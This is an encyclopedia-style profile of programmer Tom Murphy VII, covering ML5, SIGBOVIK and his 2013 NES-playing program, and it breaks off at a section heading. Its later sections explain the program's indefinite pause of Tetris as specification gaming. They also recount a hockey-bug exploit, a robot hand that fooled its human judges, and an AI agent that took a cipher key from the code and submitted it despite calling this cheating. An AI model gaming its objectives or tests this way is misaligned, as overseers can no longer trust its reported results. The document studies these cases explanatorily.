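# Tom Murphy VII: programmer, SIGBOVIK author and YouTube creator

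## Who is Tom Murphy VII, and what has his career been?

Tom Murphy VII, who goes by Tom 7, is an American computer scientist and software engineer living in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. He holds a doctorate in programming languages from Carnegie Mellon University and works for Google. For more than twenty years, he has turned joke ideas into working projects in his free time. He publishes many of them as papers at SIGBOVIK, a joke computer science conference at Carnegie Mellon, and presents them in videos on his YouTube channel, suckerpinch.

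Viewers of Tom Murphy VII's YouTube channel know him mostly for a long run of strange engineering projects. Readers on AI safety know him mostly for a 2013 program that learned to play Nintendo games from a recording of a person playing them. When the program was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. Writers on AI safety use the episode as an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Murphy wrote the program for a paper at SIGBOVIK, where he had published before, and was not working on AI safety at the time.

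### Carnegie Mellon and Google

Murphy came to Pittsburgh in the 1990s as a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate, according to *Meet Tom Seven, who ran every single street in the city* (2023), a profile by the local public radio station WESA. He stayed for graduate school. On his home page, he dates his doctorate from 2001 to 2007 and lists Robert Harper and Karl Crary as his advisors. His thesis, *Modal Types for Mobile Code*, is dated May 13, 2008, so he seems to have considered graduate school finished some months before the final text appeared.

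His field was type systems, the rules a compiler uses to reject certain faulty programs before they run. For his thesis he designed ML5, a language in which one program runs across several computers, and he wrote many of his proofs in a form that a computer could check. He and his advisors published parts of the work at established logic conferences in 2004 and 2005. He still writes about the subject with affection ("I love programming languages to the max"), and he suspects that people who think all languages are the same have less fun programming than he does.

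After his doctorate he went into industry. The program of Strange Loop, a software conference where he gave the talk *Learnfun and Playfun* about his Nintendo work, describes him as a "professional software-person and whimsical research-hobbyist". *How Pac Tom spent 16 years running through every street in Pittsburgh*, a 2023 post on YouTube's official blog, introduces him as a software engineer at Google, and in it he mentions having a full-time job. He was still a Google engineer in October 2025, when he spoke about geometry for Quanta Magazine's *First Shape Found That Can’t Pass Through Itself*. The public record doesn't include the year he started or the products he works on. His own home page doesn't mention Google and describes him as "just a guy with a PhD, some papers, and a bunch of projects".

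The press has twice got his position wrong, perhaps because he keeps his job so far in the background. Smithsonian magazine's *This Computer Could Soon Beat You At Super Mario Bros*, which covered the Nintendo program in 2013, called him a PhD student in computer science, though his thesis was five years old by then. The mistake makes the program sound like university research, when it was the hobby project of someone who had already left. In 2025, Scientific American's *This New Shape Breaks an ‘Unbreakable’ 3D Geometry Rule* called him an "independent computer science researcher". That is closer, because he does his geometry apart from his day job, as Quanta Magazine noted, but a reader would naturally assume from the phrase that he has no employer, when he works for a very large one.

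### SIGBOVIK

SIGBOVIK stands for Special Interest Group on Harry Q. Bovik. The name imitates those of SIGPLAN, SIGGRAPH and the other special interest groups through which the Association for Computing Machinery, computer science's main professional society, runs many of the field's conferences. SIGBOVIK's parent body is the Association for Computational Heresy, a mock society based at Carnegie Mellon. Bovik is a fictional researcher there whose work the conference claims to celebrate. The organizers give the Q a new meaning whenever they write it out, and the association's front page uses both Quandle and Quantifiability.

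The first conference took place in 2007, supposedly in honor of what the SIGBOVIK organizers called Bovik's "0x40th birthday" (0x40 is 64 in hexadecimal). It has been held every spring since, on or near April Fools' Day. In Portfolium's *SIGBOVIK* (2013), a volunteer organizer described a one-day event and the work of persuading graduate students and some undergraduates to submit papers. People usually gather in a Carnegie Mellon auditorium in the early evening. The 2020 conference moved online because of the pandemic, and the 2026 conference was on April 10.

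Much of SIGBOVIK's humor comes from closely imitating academic procedure. Its call for papers for the edition where Murphy presented the Nintendo program addressed "All Students, Faculty, Staff, and Sentient AIs". It sets deadlines, then extended deadlines, then final ones. In 2020 the organizers invited "triple blind" reviews and were willing to accept a review without a paper. The proceedings are a bound volume, sold in paperback and free to download, with a real serial number of the kind libraries use for journals.

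The range of papers SIGBOVIK accepts keeps it from being only a comedy night. The organizers of SIGBOVIK (2020) sorted all research by whether the idea is serious and whether its realization is. Other conferences already cover serious realizations of serious ideas, so the organizers ask for papers from the "three neglected quadrants": silly ideas carried out as a joke, serious ideas carried out as a joke, and silly ideas carried out in earnest. Most of the work Murphy is known for is of the last kind. He starts with a ridiculous premise, writes the software, and reports what it did.

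Some papers don't fit even that scheme. Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer, went through one year's volume in Microsoft's *In search of the Ballmer Peak, and other results from SIGBOVIK 2024* (2024). He found a computer-assisted proof of the false claim that the number *e* is rational, and an experiment to find the best blood alcohol level for writing code. He also found what he called a real research paper, in which Jed Grabman applied a theorem from the mathematics of games to an elimination round on a Korean reality show. Chen, who had studied under two of the founders of that branch of mathematics, said it was the sort of thing they would have worked out as a goofy exercise.

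A reader of the proceedings therefore can't tell from the venue whether a result is true. Murphy plainly had this in mind in 2013, when he ended the abstract of the Nintendo paper with a disclaimer for the SIGBOVIK audience: "This work is 100% real." The organizers later advertised the paper on the SIGBOVIK 2014 site under "Popular SIGBOVIK Research", with a headline in the clickbait style of the day.

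### The papers before 2013

By then Murphy had been writing such papers for some time. The table of contents of the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2012* (2012) lists four papers under his name. One, with three co-authors, concerns algorithms for a drinking game, and another is titled "i-PHONE app stor: where is my pants". He signed both "Dr. Tom Murphy VII, Ph.D.", a year before Smithsonian magazine mistook him for a student. A third, with Robert J. Simmons, is "A modest proposal for the purity of programming".

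Murphy wrote the fourth, "The National Month Of Pushing Spacebar", alone. It is a parody of National Novel Writing Month, an annual event in which people try to write 50,000 words of fiction during November. Murphy had himself written a novel in a month in 2003, called *Name of Author by Title of Book*. In the paper he complains that novels need ideas, which run out shortly after the first chapter, so he proposes a competition that doesn't need any. Entrants press the spacebar 100,000 times between March 30 and April 29, 2012, or 3,226 times a day, and each ends up with a novella of about 33 blank pages.

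Much of this is comic prose, but Murphy also built the website. It counted each press, graphed each entrant's pace and let entrants follow one another's progress. It had user profiles, with a choice of two faceless grey figures for a portrait and a status message that could contain only spaces. Murphy planned to compete and expected to win.

Then, near the end, he stops to point out something odd in his data. While testing the site he had recorded the time between one press and the next, and he printed the distribution. It is a bell curve centered on about 200 milliseconds, as one would expect of a person tapping a key steadily, except that it has gaps in it at regular intervals, like the teeth of a comb. He had about a hundred intervals of 202 milliseconds and about ninety of 206, but only four of 204 and six of 205. No human finger is that particular. Murphy guessed that the Chrome browser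 was more likely to process events at certain moments, which would favor some intervals over others. He then noticed the same gaps in Safari, and he left the matter as a mystery that might never be solved. (Chrome and Safari both used the WebKit browser engine in 2012, so his first guess may have been right after all.)

The finding is very small and met no practical need, but the paper has most of the features of his better-known ones: a premise unlikely to attract funding, working software, a measurement, and some curiosity about behavior he hadn't planned. The Nintendo paper, from the following year, has the same features and a far more interesting program.

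### suckerpinch and other projects

Most people discover Murphy's work through his videos. His YouTube channel dates from 2006 and has about 201,000 subscribers and 13 million views, a large audience for its subject, though small for YouTube. He narrates the projects himself, in what YouTube called a "quasi-illustrated style", and his subjects include implausible hard drives and absurd computer architectures. He told YouTube that as an engineer he likes to do "these kinds of wild projects", and that "a key part of the Tom 7 experience" is that he makes a video about each one. A typical project therefore has a paper with the details and a video for people who will never read the paper.

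He thinks his viewers have a lot in common with Google's engineers, and some are engineers there. Colleagues have written to him unexpectedly after realizing that he works at Google too. Others have told him that he was the reason they studied computer science.

His other public projects tend to follow a rule that makes them harder or limits his time. His fonts are the main exception. Devroye's *Type Design Information Page* lists about a hundred free typefaces that Murphy made under the name Divide by Zero between 1993 and 2005, starting before he went to university. He has also made well over a dozen games for Ludum Dare, an event where programmers have 48 hours to write a game on a theme announced at the start. He often misreads the theme on purpose. For "Entire Game on One Screen", he made *Entire Screen of One Game*, which ended up in the Centre Pompidou, the modern art museum in Paris.

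In 2006 Murphy also set out to run the length of every street in Pittsburgh. He finished in October 2022, after 269 runs and 3,663.1 miles (YouTube's figure is two miles lower). The city has only about 1,500 miles of street. The rest of the distance came from a rule he called "expert mode", which required each run to start or end at his home. By the later years he was covering 20 or 30 miles to reach a few new blocks. He could walk on streets he had already done. Highways mostly did not count, and neither did the city's public staircases, though many have street signs and he liked them enough to climb them anyway. Some streets did not exist, because mapmakers had invented them to catch anyone copying the map. He tracked his progress with GPS data and, eventually, software he wrote.

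He called the project Pac Tom, after the arcade character who has to clear every corridor of a maze, and he wore a 20-pound Pac-Man costume for the last nine miles. In Pittsburgh Magazine's *How ‘Pac Tom’ Completed His 16-year-Long Goal of Running Through Every Street*, he said that crossing streets off the map felt like scoring points, which he found compelling. Difficulty seems to be much of the appeal. He told Canadian Running's *Pittsburgh “Pac-Man” runs every street in the city* that when he got too old to keep setting personal records, he "turned to new dimensions of difficulty". He once ran a marathon in real handcuffs and shackles while a friend dressed as a policeman chased him. A half-hour documentary about the street project followed, and he has since moved on to the streets of the whole surrounding county, which he does not expect to finish.

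## What did ML5, the language of his doctorate, do?

Murphy's doctoral research dealt with a common problem in programs that run on several computers at once. Some things in such a program make sense on only one of the computers. The ML5 compiler tracks which computer each thing belongs on and rejects a program that would use it on any other.

A web application, for example, runs partly in the user's browser and partly on a server. Only the server can read the database, and only the browser can change what the user sees. Programmers usually wrote the two parts as separate programs, with JavaScript for the browser and a language such as Java for the server, and neither compiler could check the other part. If the server sent the browser a file handle (the token an operating system gives a program for an open file), the browser would receive a number that meant nothing there, and nobody would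 find out until the program ran.

### ConCert and the traveling file

Murphy came across the problem as a student of Harper and Crary, while working on a project called ConCert. ConCert joined volunteers' computers into one large shared machine and gave work to the idle ones. Programmers could write for it in Grid/ML, a language in which one part of a program stayed on the user's own computer and the other parts could run on anybody's.

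In his thesis, Murphy gives the example of a program that reads numbers from a file on the user's computer, has other machines factor them, and writes the answers to a second file. If the programmer mistakenly had the factoring code write to the file itself, the Grid/ML compiler did not report the error, and the program aborted when it reached that step.

Murphy wanted a compiler that would let a file handle leave the user's computer and check only where the program used it. Java's system for calls between machines checked whether it could send an object at the moment of sending it, which Murphy thought was a design mistake. He changed his example so that each remote machine returned a function that would write the answer to the file, and only the user's computer ran that function. The file handle goes out and comes back, but the program is safe because no other machine tries to use it. A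 check at the moment of sending would still stop the program, because it happens before the system can know whether anyone will misuse the handle. It also happens too late to reject an unsafe program before it runs.

### Worlds, types and proofs

He found a way to do this in modal logic, where, unlike in ordinary logic, a statement can be true from one standpoint and false from another. Logicians call these standpoints worlds, so "it is raining" can be true in one world and false in another.

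The connection with programming comes from the Curry-Howard correspondence, a long-established way of reading types as propositions and programs as proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. A function that takes an A and returns a B does the same with data, so it counts as a proof of the proposition. The types of ML, the language family that ML5 extends, match ordinary logic in this way. Murphy applied the same reading to modal logic, treating its worlds as computers. In his notation, M : A @ w means that M is an expression of type A that makes sense at world w.

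Modal logics differ in which worlds can reach which others. Murphy chose one called S5, because its worlds behave like computers on a network: each can contact itself, connections run both ways, and one machine can forward messages for another. S5 also gives the programmer some unusual types:

- □A is code that can run at any world and produce an A.
- ◇A is the address of an A that exists at some world.
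- A at w is a package containing an A for use at w.

The theorems of S5 then make sense as facts about networks. For example, □A implies A, because code that runs anywhere will run here. A doesn't imply □A, because some values can't move, and ◇A doesn't imply A, because having the address of a value is different from having the value.

S5 was still awkward as a programming language. Under its usual rules, a single step in a proof can combine facts from two or three worlds. In a program, each of those steps would require computers to communicate, perhaps without the programmer noticing. Murphy called this "action at a distance". He rewrote the rules so that each step happens at one world, with a single exception called get:

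If M : A @ w′ and A is mobile, then get[w′] M : A @ w.

A program at w can run M at w′ and use the result back at w, provided that the result has a mobile type. A type is mobile if its values make sense at every world. Numbers and strings are mobile, and a pair is mobile if both of its parts are. Reference cells, which are changeable slots in one computer's memory, aren't mobile, and neither are functions, since they may do something that has to happen at a particular world. The package A at w is mobile whatever is inside, because the label stays on it. Other worlds can pass it along but can't use the contents. Without the mobility condition, anything true at one world would be true at all of them, so there would be no reason to distinguish between worlds.

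### One program in two places

The first ML5 program in the thesis displays the server's version number in the user's browser. The program begins by declaring what exists where:

```
extern val version : unit -> string @ server
extern val alert : string -> unit @ home
```

Here `home` is the browser, where the program starts. The function `version` takes no input and returns a string, and it belongs to the server. The function `alert` shows a string to the user, and it belongs to the browser. The compiler accepts this line in the browser's part of the program:

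```
val s = from server get version ()
```

The call to `version` happens on the server, and the result is a string, which is mobile, so the browser can keep it as `s` and pass it to `alert`. If the programmer forgets where `version` lives and writes the line below in the same place, the compiler rejects it:

```
val s = version ()
```

The types of the two functions are fine, and an ordinary ML compiler would have no complaint. The only thing wrong is the world.

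The mobility condition catches a different mistake. Suppose the server keeps a visitor count in a reference cell. A program can read the cell on the server and bring the number back to the browser, but it can't use `get` to bring back the cell itself, because the browser would then have a reference to a slot in the server's memory.

Most code doesn't depend on where it runs. A function that applies some operation to every item in a list works equally well on either side, and moving it by hand before each use would be tedious. ML5 therefore lets a definition be valid at every world, and the compiler works out which definitions qualify. A program that uses no local resources looks like ordinary ML and needs few or no changes.

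### What the compiler produced

Murphy's compiler, ML5/pgh, was by his count the seventh he had written or worked on for an ML-like language. It compiled one source file into JavaScript for the browser and a simple bytecode for the server. He also wrote the web server, Server 5, which interpreted the bytecode. When a user visited the application's address, Server 5 started a new copy of the program and sent the browser its half of the code, along with standard JavaScript for communicating with the server.

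The compiler also needed a way to send things that the other side couldn't use, such as the file handle in the factoring program. Murphy kept the real object in a table on the computer it belonged to and sent only its index in the table, a step he called desiccation. When the index came back, the program used it to look up the object, which he called reconstitution. Entries stay in the table forever, because the program can't easily check whether another computer still has the index. Murphy didn't think this mattered much for web programs, because they usually run for a short time and people already put up with browsers that leak memory.

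### What he proved

Murphy argues in his thesis that modal types are an "elegant and practical" way to control local resources. His case for elegance consists mostly of computer-checked proofs, which take up more than 130 pages of appendix. He wrote them in Twelf, a system for describing logics and programming languages.

One group of proofs concerns his change to S5, which forces almost every step to happen at one world. He showed that this didn't make any true statements impossible to prove or any safe programs impossible to write. Any proof in the usual system has a counterpart in his, with get inserted wherever the original jumps between worlds. Adding get also doesn't make anything provable that the usual system can't prove, because anything of mobile type that is provable at one world was already provable at the others.

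Another group of proofs concerns a small version of the language and the first stages of a compiler for it. Murphy proved that the type system is sound, and that each stage turns a well-typed program into another well-typed program. The second result doesn't guarantee that the compiled program behaves like the original. A compiler that replaced every addition with a subtraction would also satisfy it, since the types would still match. The proofs were still laborious, and for one stage he needed twelve nearly identical versions of the same easy lemma.

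The real compiler had many features that the small, idealized one lacked, and Murphy argued only informally that the real compiler was correct. He stopped formalizing when he felt the intellectual returns were diminishing. The computer therefore checked the design of the language and the idealized compiler, but not the software that people could run.

To show that ML5 was practical, Murphy presented a page that displays and edits one database entry, a chat program for two people, a wiki and a spreadsheet. All four worked, but the wiki and the chat program had problems. The first version of the wiki was too slow for more than a few dozen characters of text, and even after much optimization a medium-sized page could take up to a second to display. The chat program sent the whole message to the server at every keypress, and an earlier version could arrive late and overwrite a newer one. The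 type system did not prevent this because Murphy had left failures and the timing of simultaneous events outside the project. The demonstrations are decent evidence that one could write web applications in ML5, but they are too small to show that a team would want to.

### Where ML5 departs from S5

Two years after the thesis, Licata and Harper (2010) asked why ML5 differed from the logic it came from. In *A Monadic Formalization of ML5*, they translated the language into Agda, a programming language whose types can state theorems, and explained three differences.

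They began with get and its mobility condition, which S5 doesn't have. In their translation, a type is mobile exactly when it stands for the same set of values at every world. The type of integers is mobile, but the type of references to integers isn't, because a reference belongs to the world that holds the memory.

Unlike S5, ML5 also restricts where a program can inspect a value that could be one of two things, such as a result or an error message. The program has to run at the value's own world to find out which it is and act on the answer. Licata and Harper said the restriction arises because ML5 treats what the program inspects as a computation that may still have to run, and running it ties the program to a place. Inspecting a finished value requires no communication, so they proposed lifting the restriction in that case.

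ML5 had two types for things that are valid at every world. Programs created values of both types in the same way but used them under slightly different rules, and Licata and Harper showed that one of the types was unnecessary.

Licata and Harper's revised ML5 adds five rules and removes eight, all of which a programmer can recover from what remains. In the original, a program holding a mobile value labeled for another world could change the label only by sending the value there and back. The revision changes the label locally, which avoids some needless network traffic. Licata and Harper also tried the idea on a small example in which a browser gives the server code to run later, and that code calls back to the browser. The example needs two uses of get, and leaving out either one is a type error. They hadn't finished proving that their translation agrees with how ML5 programs run, and left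 that for future work.

ML5 doesn't seem to have found users beyond the people who studied it. *Eliom* (2019), a paper about a later language for writing the browser and server parts of an application together, praises ML5's "very rich type system" but regrets that it has no module system, which helps programmers divide large programs into separate pieces. Murphy had left modules out for simplicity and believed they would fit the language. The paper also suggests that his modal types could do much the same job as Eliom's labels for browser and server code. Another programmer, joom, started to reimplement the small version of ML5 in Agda, aiming to compile it to JavaScript and then prove the compiler correct. The project, *modal*, has no releases, and its listing on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows no changes after April 2017.

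### The Cult of the Bound Variable

During his doctorate, Murphy also did serious language engineering for a game. Carnegie Mellon's programming languages group ran the July 2006 ICFP Programming Contest, an annual event connected with the International Conference on Functional Programming. The source release (ICFP Programming Contest, 2007) lists six judges, including Murphy, Licata, Crary and Harper.

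The contest centered on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. According to *UM-32*, an entry in Esolang, a wiki about odd programming languages, the machine had eight registers and 14 instructions and was supposedly invented in 200 BC by a secret society called the Cult of the Bound Variable. Contestants first had to build the machine from its specification, then use it to run the society's codex, an encrypted file. One entrant's account, *ICFPC 2006* (2006), describes entering a password, unpacking a second program and finding UMIX inside, a small multi-user operating system that allowed guest logins.

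The other puzzles were in there too, including an adventure game based on a logic that restricts how a proof may use its assumptions, and a programming language made of two-dimensional circuits, according to the judges' technical report, *The Cult of the Bound Variable* (2006). All of this had to run on a machine with 14 instructions, so the judges designed an ML-like language for it, wrote an optimizing compiler, and used the language for most of the contest. They also released several versions of the machine. The fastest is in the folder "x86-tom", which is presumably Murphy's.

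By the end of the three days, 365 teams totaling 700 programmers had solved at least one task. In Microsoft's *ICFP Programming Contest*, a developer who had entered several times called the 2006 edition his favorite and said he was "rather in awe" of the group behind it.

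## How did his program learn to play Nintendo games, and why did it pause Tetris?

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents two programs that together play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console. The first, learnfun, works out what counts as progress from a short recording of a person playing. The second, playfun, searches for button presses that produce more progress. Neither program contains information about any particular game. Murphy's stated motive was to save time, since home computers had become fast enough to play the games for him.

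### learnfun

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a number from 0 to 255. With so little room, game programmers usually kept each important fact in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the world and another the level. An emulator, a program that simulates the console, can read every byte after each frame, 60 times a second. learnfun uses only these numbers, not the picture or sound.

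Murphy assumed that winning always means some value goes up, but a single byte is often not enough to track this. A player who finishes the third level of world 1 goes on to the fourth and then to the first level of world 2, so the level number rises and then falls. The pair (world, level) goes from (1, 3) to (1, 4) to (2, 1), and it rises every time in lexicographic order, which compares pairs by the first item that differs, as a dictionary does with words. The pair (1, 4) comes after (1, 3) because the worlds are equal and 4 is more than 3, and (2, 1) comes after (1, 4) because 2 is more than 1. The same rule works for a score too large to fit in one byte.

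learnfun builds lists of memory locations that behave like this pair. It starts with an empty list and keeps adding locations at random to the end, subject to two conditions. The list as a whole must never go down from one frame to the next in the part of the recording under study. The new location must also go up at least once while all the earlier ones stay the same, which keeps out bytes that never change. When no other location qualifies, the list is finished, and it becomes one objective function, a rule for saying which of two states of the game is better.

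Some of these lists are useless, such as one with only the high byte of the score, which goes up once in the whole recording. Others are good but would fail the first condition over a whole recording, because Mario sometimes has to walk left to get around an obstacle. Murphy therefore had learnfun build many lists, some from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it and some from widely spaced frames. The program then weighted each list by how well it described the whole recording.

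To find the weight, learnfun sorts all the values that a list took during the recording and converts each to a fraction, from 0 for the lowest to nearly 1 for the highest. If v is that fraction, then:

weight = v(last frame) − v(first frame)

A list that would get a negative weight gets zero instead. Murphy's code originally calculated the weight by adding up the changes from each frame to the next, which should equal the last value minus the first because the values in between cancel out. But the code started one step too early, with an imaginary frame whose value was 0, so the weight was just the last frame's value. A list that fell from 0.9 to 0.4 got a weight of 0.4 instead of 0. Murphy noticed the mistake only when he had to explain the formula in the paper.

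### playfun

An emulator can save the complete state of a game and return to it later, which is the "time travel" in the paper's full title. Murphy's program, playfun, uses this to try out button presses before choosing which to make.

Murphy's first version tried all 256 combinations of the controller's eight buttons at every frame and kept whichever one scored best. Mario twitched in place, because pressing a button for a sixtieth of a second rarely changes anything by the next frame. Murphy then split his recorded button presses into chunks of 10 frames, or a sixth of a second, and had the program choose among those. Mario now ran and jumped, but he still died a lot, because by the time a death shows up in the console's memory, it is usually several frames too late to prevent it.

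The version in the paper looks further ahead. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, and builds them mostly from the recorded chunks. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. Play each candidate in the emulator, then play out all 40 futures from the resulting position, and score how far the objectives have risen.
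3. Commit to the candidate with the best score, counting only the futures that turned out well.
4. Throw out the worst futures, replace some of them with altered copies of the best one, and add new chunks to the end of any that have become too short.

At first, Murphy had also counted the worst futures against a move, which made Mario hesitant around pits. He decided this was silly, because a player can ignore a bad plan when there is a better one. The emulator always gives the same result for the same button presses, so once playfun has found a good future, it can follow that future exactly.

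Sometimes playfun also returns to a saved state several hundred frames earlier and tries to improve on what it has done since then by pressing random buttons, swapping left with right, or leaving out some button presses. It keeps a new version only if that version scores better on the objectives.

This process is slow because it requires 1,600 simulations (40 candidates with 40 futures each) for every sixth of a second of play. Murphy saved time by storing results and dividing the work among a dozen processes, but a high-end desktop computer still took about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play.

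### Results by game

Murphy developed the programs using Super Mario Bros. and spent about six weekends trying to get Mario past one ledge in level 1-2, which has four coins on it and leads nowhere. Mario would climb up for the coins and then jump against the wall until time ran out, instead of turning around and dropping back down. Murphy added backtracking specifically to solve this, but it didn't help.

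After Murphy corrected the weights, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level on the first try. He then jumped into the first pit in level 1-3. Murphy concluded that he should have focused more on the objectives than on the search.

With the bug fixed, playfun finished level 1-1 every time and 1-2 in each of about three attempts, but had limited success on 1-3. It also exploited errors in the game. Super Mario Bros. counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even if the enemy is above him, and playfun used this to bounce off an enemy over Mario's head and reach a platform.

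The other games were a fairer test, because Murphy used the settings from Super Mario Bros. and reported the first run of every game he tried. The program did well for several levels of Hudson's Adventure Island, which is also about running to the right. In The Karate Kid, it got further through a tournament than Murphy had in his recording, even though the main goal is to reduce the opponent's health and learnfun could only look for numbers that go up. It also colored two dinosaurs in Color a Dinosaur, which has no goal.

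Pac-Man was alarming to watch because he chased ghosts down corridors and ran straight at them, but playfun had already checked that they would turn away in time. Eventually he was so far from the remaining dots that none of the 40 futures reached one. With nothing to gain, he ran into the ghosts and died on the first level with 13 dots left.

Murphy was surprised that the program worked on Bubble Bobble at all. The player traps monsters in bubbles on a single screen, so there is no obvious direction of progress. The program reached level 5, although Murphy's recording had stopped at the beginning of level 4. Early on, the program wasted lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner where the character reappears. On its last life, with monsters closing in, it paused the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters.

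In Tetris, the program placed pieces "worse than random", by Murphy's description, and cleared no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. "Truly, the only winning move is not to play," he wrote, borrowing a line from *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a military computer.

### Why the program paused

playfun was able to pause because Murphy had pressed Start in his recording. Tetris opens with several screens of menus, and he used the button to get through them, so it was among the chunks from which playfun built its futures. During play the same button pauses the game. The program had no information about either use. It spent the first several seconds of its run going back and forth between the menu and the title screen.

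The objectives explain why pausing scored well. Some of the Tetris objectives seem to have included the score, which was their closest measure of good play. But Tetris gives a few points for putting down any piece, so stacking pieces quickly looked like progress. Clearing a line earns more points but takes several well-placed pieces, and the longest future the program considered covered only about 13 seconds.

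Other objectives seem to have been frame counters, numbers that the game increases as time passes. Murphy's formula gives nearly the maximum weight to a counter that starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest. In a recording of someone playing reasonably well, progress also increases with time, so learnfun couldn't distinguish a measure of progress from a counter that would have gone up however badly Murphy played.

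Murphy had already run into this problem while developing playfun. The futures sometimes filled up with the chunk in which the player presses nothing, because waiting raised the frame counters and the number that tracks the game's position in its music. He limited the weights of the chunks to prevent this. He thought paused states in Bubble Bobble probably looked like modest progress for the same reason. Pausing also gave playfun time to generate new futures until one was better than staying paused.

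He didn't explain the Tetris pause in the same detail, so applying this account to it is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Some counters presumably kept rising while the game was paused. Resuming would have ended the game almost at once and probably reset some of the numbers that the objectives rewarded. In Bubble Bobble the program could eventually find a way out by trying new futures, but in Tetris there was no way out. Mario can wait by standing still, but the pieces in Tetris keep falling unless the game is paused.

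### From the press to the lists

The press enjoyed the program in 2013 and mostly wrote about how well it played Mario. Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* noted the April 1 conference date and reported finding no sign of a prank. Yirka (2013), in *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games*, saw the method as the main novelty, since other game-playing programs imitated people by watching the screen. The New Yorker was interested in the program's generality, describing a machine that could learn "not one game but many" in a passage reproduced by Siegel (2013) in *Can Super Mario save artificial intelligence?* Murphy made a similar claim in his Strange Loop abstract, saying the approach worked on dozens of games without modification, though some results were "hilariously bad". The best short description may be *Bot that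 plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, the title of a thread on TASVideos, a site for people who use emulators to finish games as fast as possible.

On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, a thread titled *NES-game playing AI* appeared in the same month as the paper. One commenter responded to the pause with the word "Wireheading", the forum's term for an agent that gets its reward directly without doing anything useful. Another argued that the program was a good reply to anyone who says their AI would never do something so stupid. A third noted that the program had learned its objective from human behavior, and that jumping into a pit was a good idea by that objective but not by ours.

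The episode reached a larger audience through Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who began a public list of such cases in 2018. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, titled "Tetris pass", reads: "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing". Two other entries also come from playfun: the deaths in Bubble Bobble, and a hockey game from a later video. In the hockey game, the program was about to lose and forced a draw by using a bug to make an opposing player disappear. Together, the entries show that fixing one case can leave others unsolved. An easy fix for Tetris, such as taking away the Start button (which Murphy considered and didn't like), would not stop the program from using the hockey bug.

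Saying that the program paused Tetris "to avoid losing" describes the result reasonably well but is misleading about the cause, because the program had no instruction not to lose. A program built to avoid losing would have preserved Mario's lives better, but the same code threw him into a pit in level 1-3. Murphy explained that the fall set Mario back only one screen and that the objectives didn't include lives.

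Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, a 2018 article about Krakovna's list, said that Murphy had used high scores to teach the AI, which then paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". But he gave it no target, and the score mattered only because it was among the numbers that had gone up in his recording. Kotaku also introduced the whole list as cases of reinforcement learning, in which a program changes its behavior over many attempts according to the rewards it receives. playfun didn't work that way, and it had no neural network. It found the pause by looking ahead from one position, much as a chess program finds a move, not by playing thousands of games of Tetris. The only thing it adjusted during play was how often it used each chunk.

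### A badly stated goal or a badly learned one?

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna (2020) wrote that such behavior satisfies "the literal specification of an objective", which suggests that somebody specified one. The usual example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers rewarded a program for its score, expecting it to finish the race, but it drove in circles around a lagoon hitting the same three targets. The researchers had chosen the wrong thing to reward. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also describes specification gaming as something that can happen after a human designer has specified the objective.

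Nobody specified an objective for Tetris. learnfun inferred one from a recording and got part of it wrong. Murphy's choices allowed the error. He decided that winning meant numbers going up, and he deliberately kept the method crude to show that such a simple idea could play these games at all. But those were rules for learning a goal, and they produced a fairly good one for Mario.

The distinction matters because a person can rewrite a badly stated goal, whereas a program that has learned a goal badly needs better evidence. Murphy mentions in passing that a recording of the player dying might provide this evidence, but he left it out because it would have complicated the design. A frame counter goes up whether the player is winning or losing, so with a second recording, learnfun could in principle have detected that the counter doesn't indicate either.

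AI safety researchers generally use the label for both kinds of failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a program could also exploit a learned reward function if the function gives absurdly high values to some unusual states. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) classed such cases as "reward gaming" and said that a better model of the reward would solve them in principle. Krakovna's list includes several, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Krakovna, retells the best known. In that case, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which ones came closer to grasping an object. The program learned to put the hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges see depth. The judges could also correct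 the program as it learned, whereas learnfun got one recording and no corrections.

"Badly learned" is therefore the more exact description of the Tetris case. "Specification gaming" is correct in the broad sense, but it fits the pause better than the rest of the game, because Krakovna reserves the term for behavior that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The program stacked pieces poorly even by its own objectives, since clearing lines would have earned more points, and a longer search might have improved its stacking. With a longer search it would probably still have paused, because pausing was the better choice under its objectives in that position.

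Murphy drew no lesson about safety from this in the paper. He complained that the Start button kept turning up "in annoying ways", and for future work he planned mostly to remove arbitrary constants and improve the search. Dharna and colleagues report that today's large AI models haven't solved the underlying problem and can make it worse. In one case from *Tmax* (2026), an AI agent tasked with breaking a cipher took the key from the cipher's code, called this cheating in its written reasoning, and submitted the answer anyway.

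## What has he built since, and what has he said about AI?

After the Nintendo paper, Murphy kept writing software under rules he made up. He re-edited *Star Wars* to put the dialogue in alphabetical order. On his home page, he suspects, with some unease, that this is his most famous accomplishment. He also reverse-emulated Nintendo hardware so that an NES seemed to run games made for its successor, wrote 30 strange and mostly weak chess programs, and built hard drives that nobody wanted or needed.

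### A compiler that produces text

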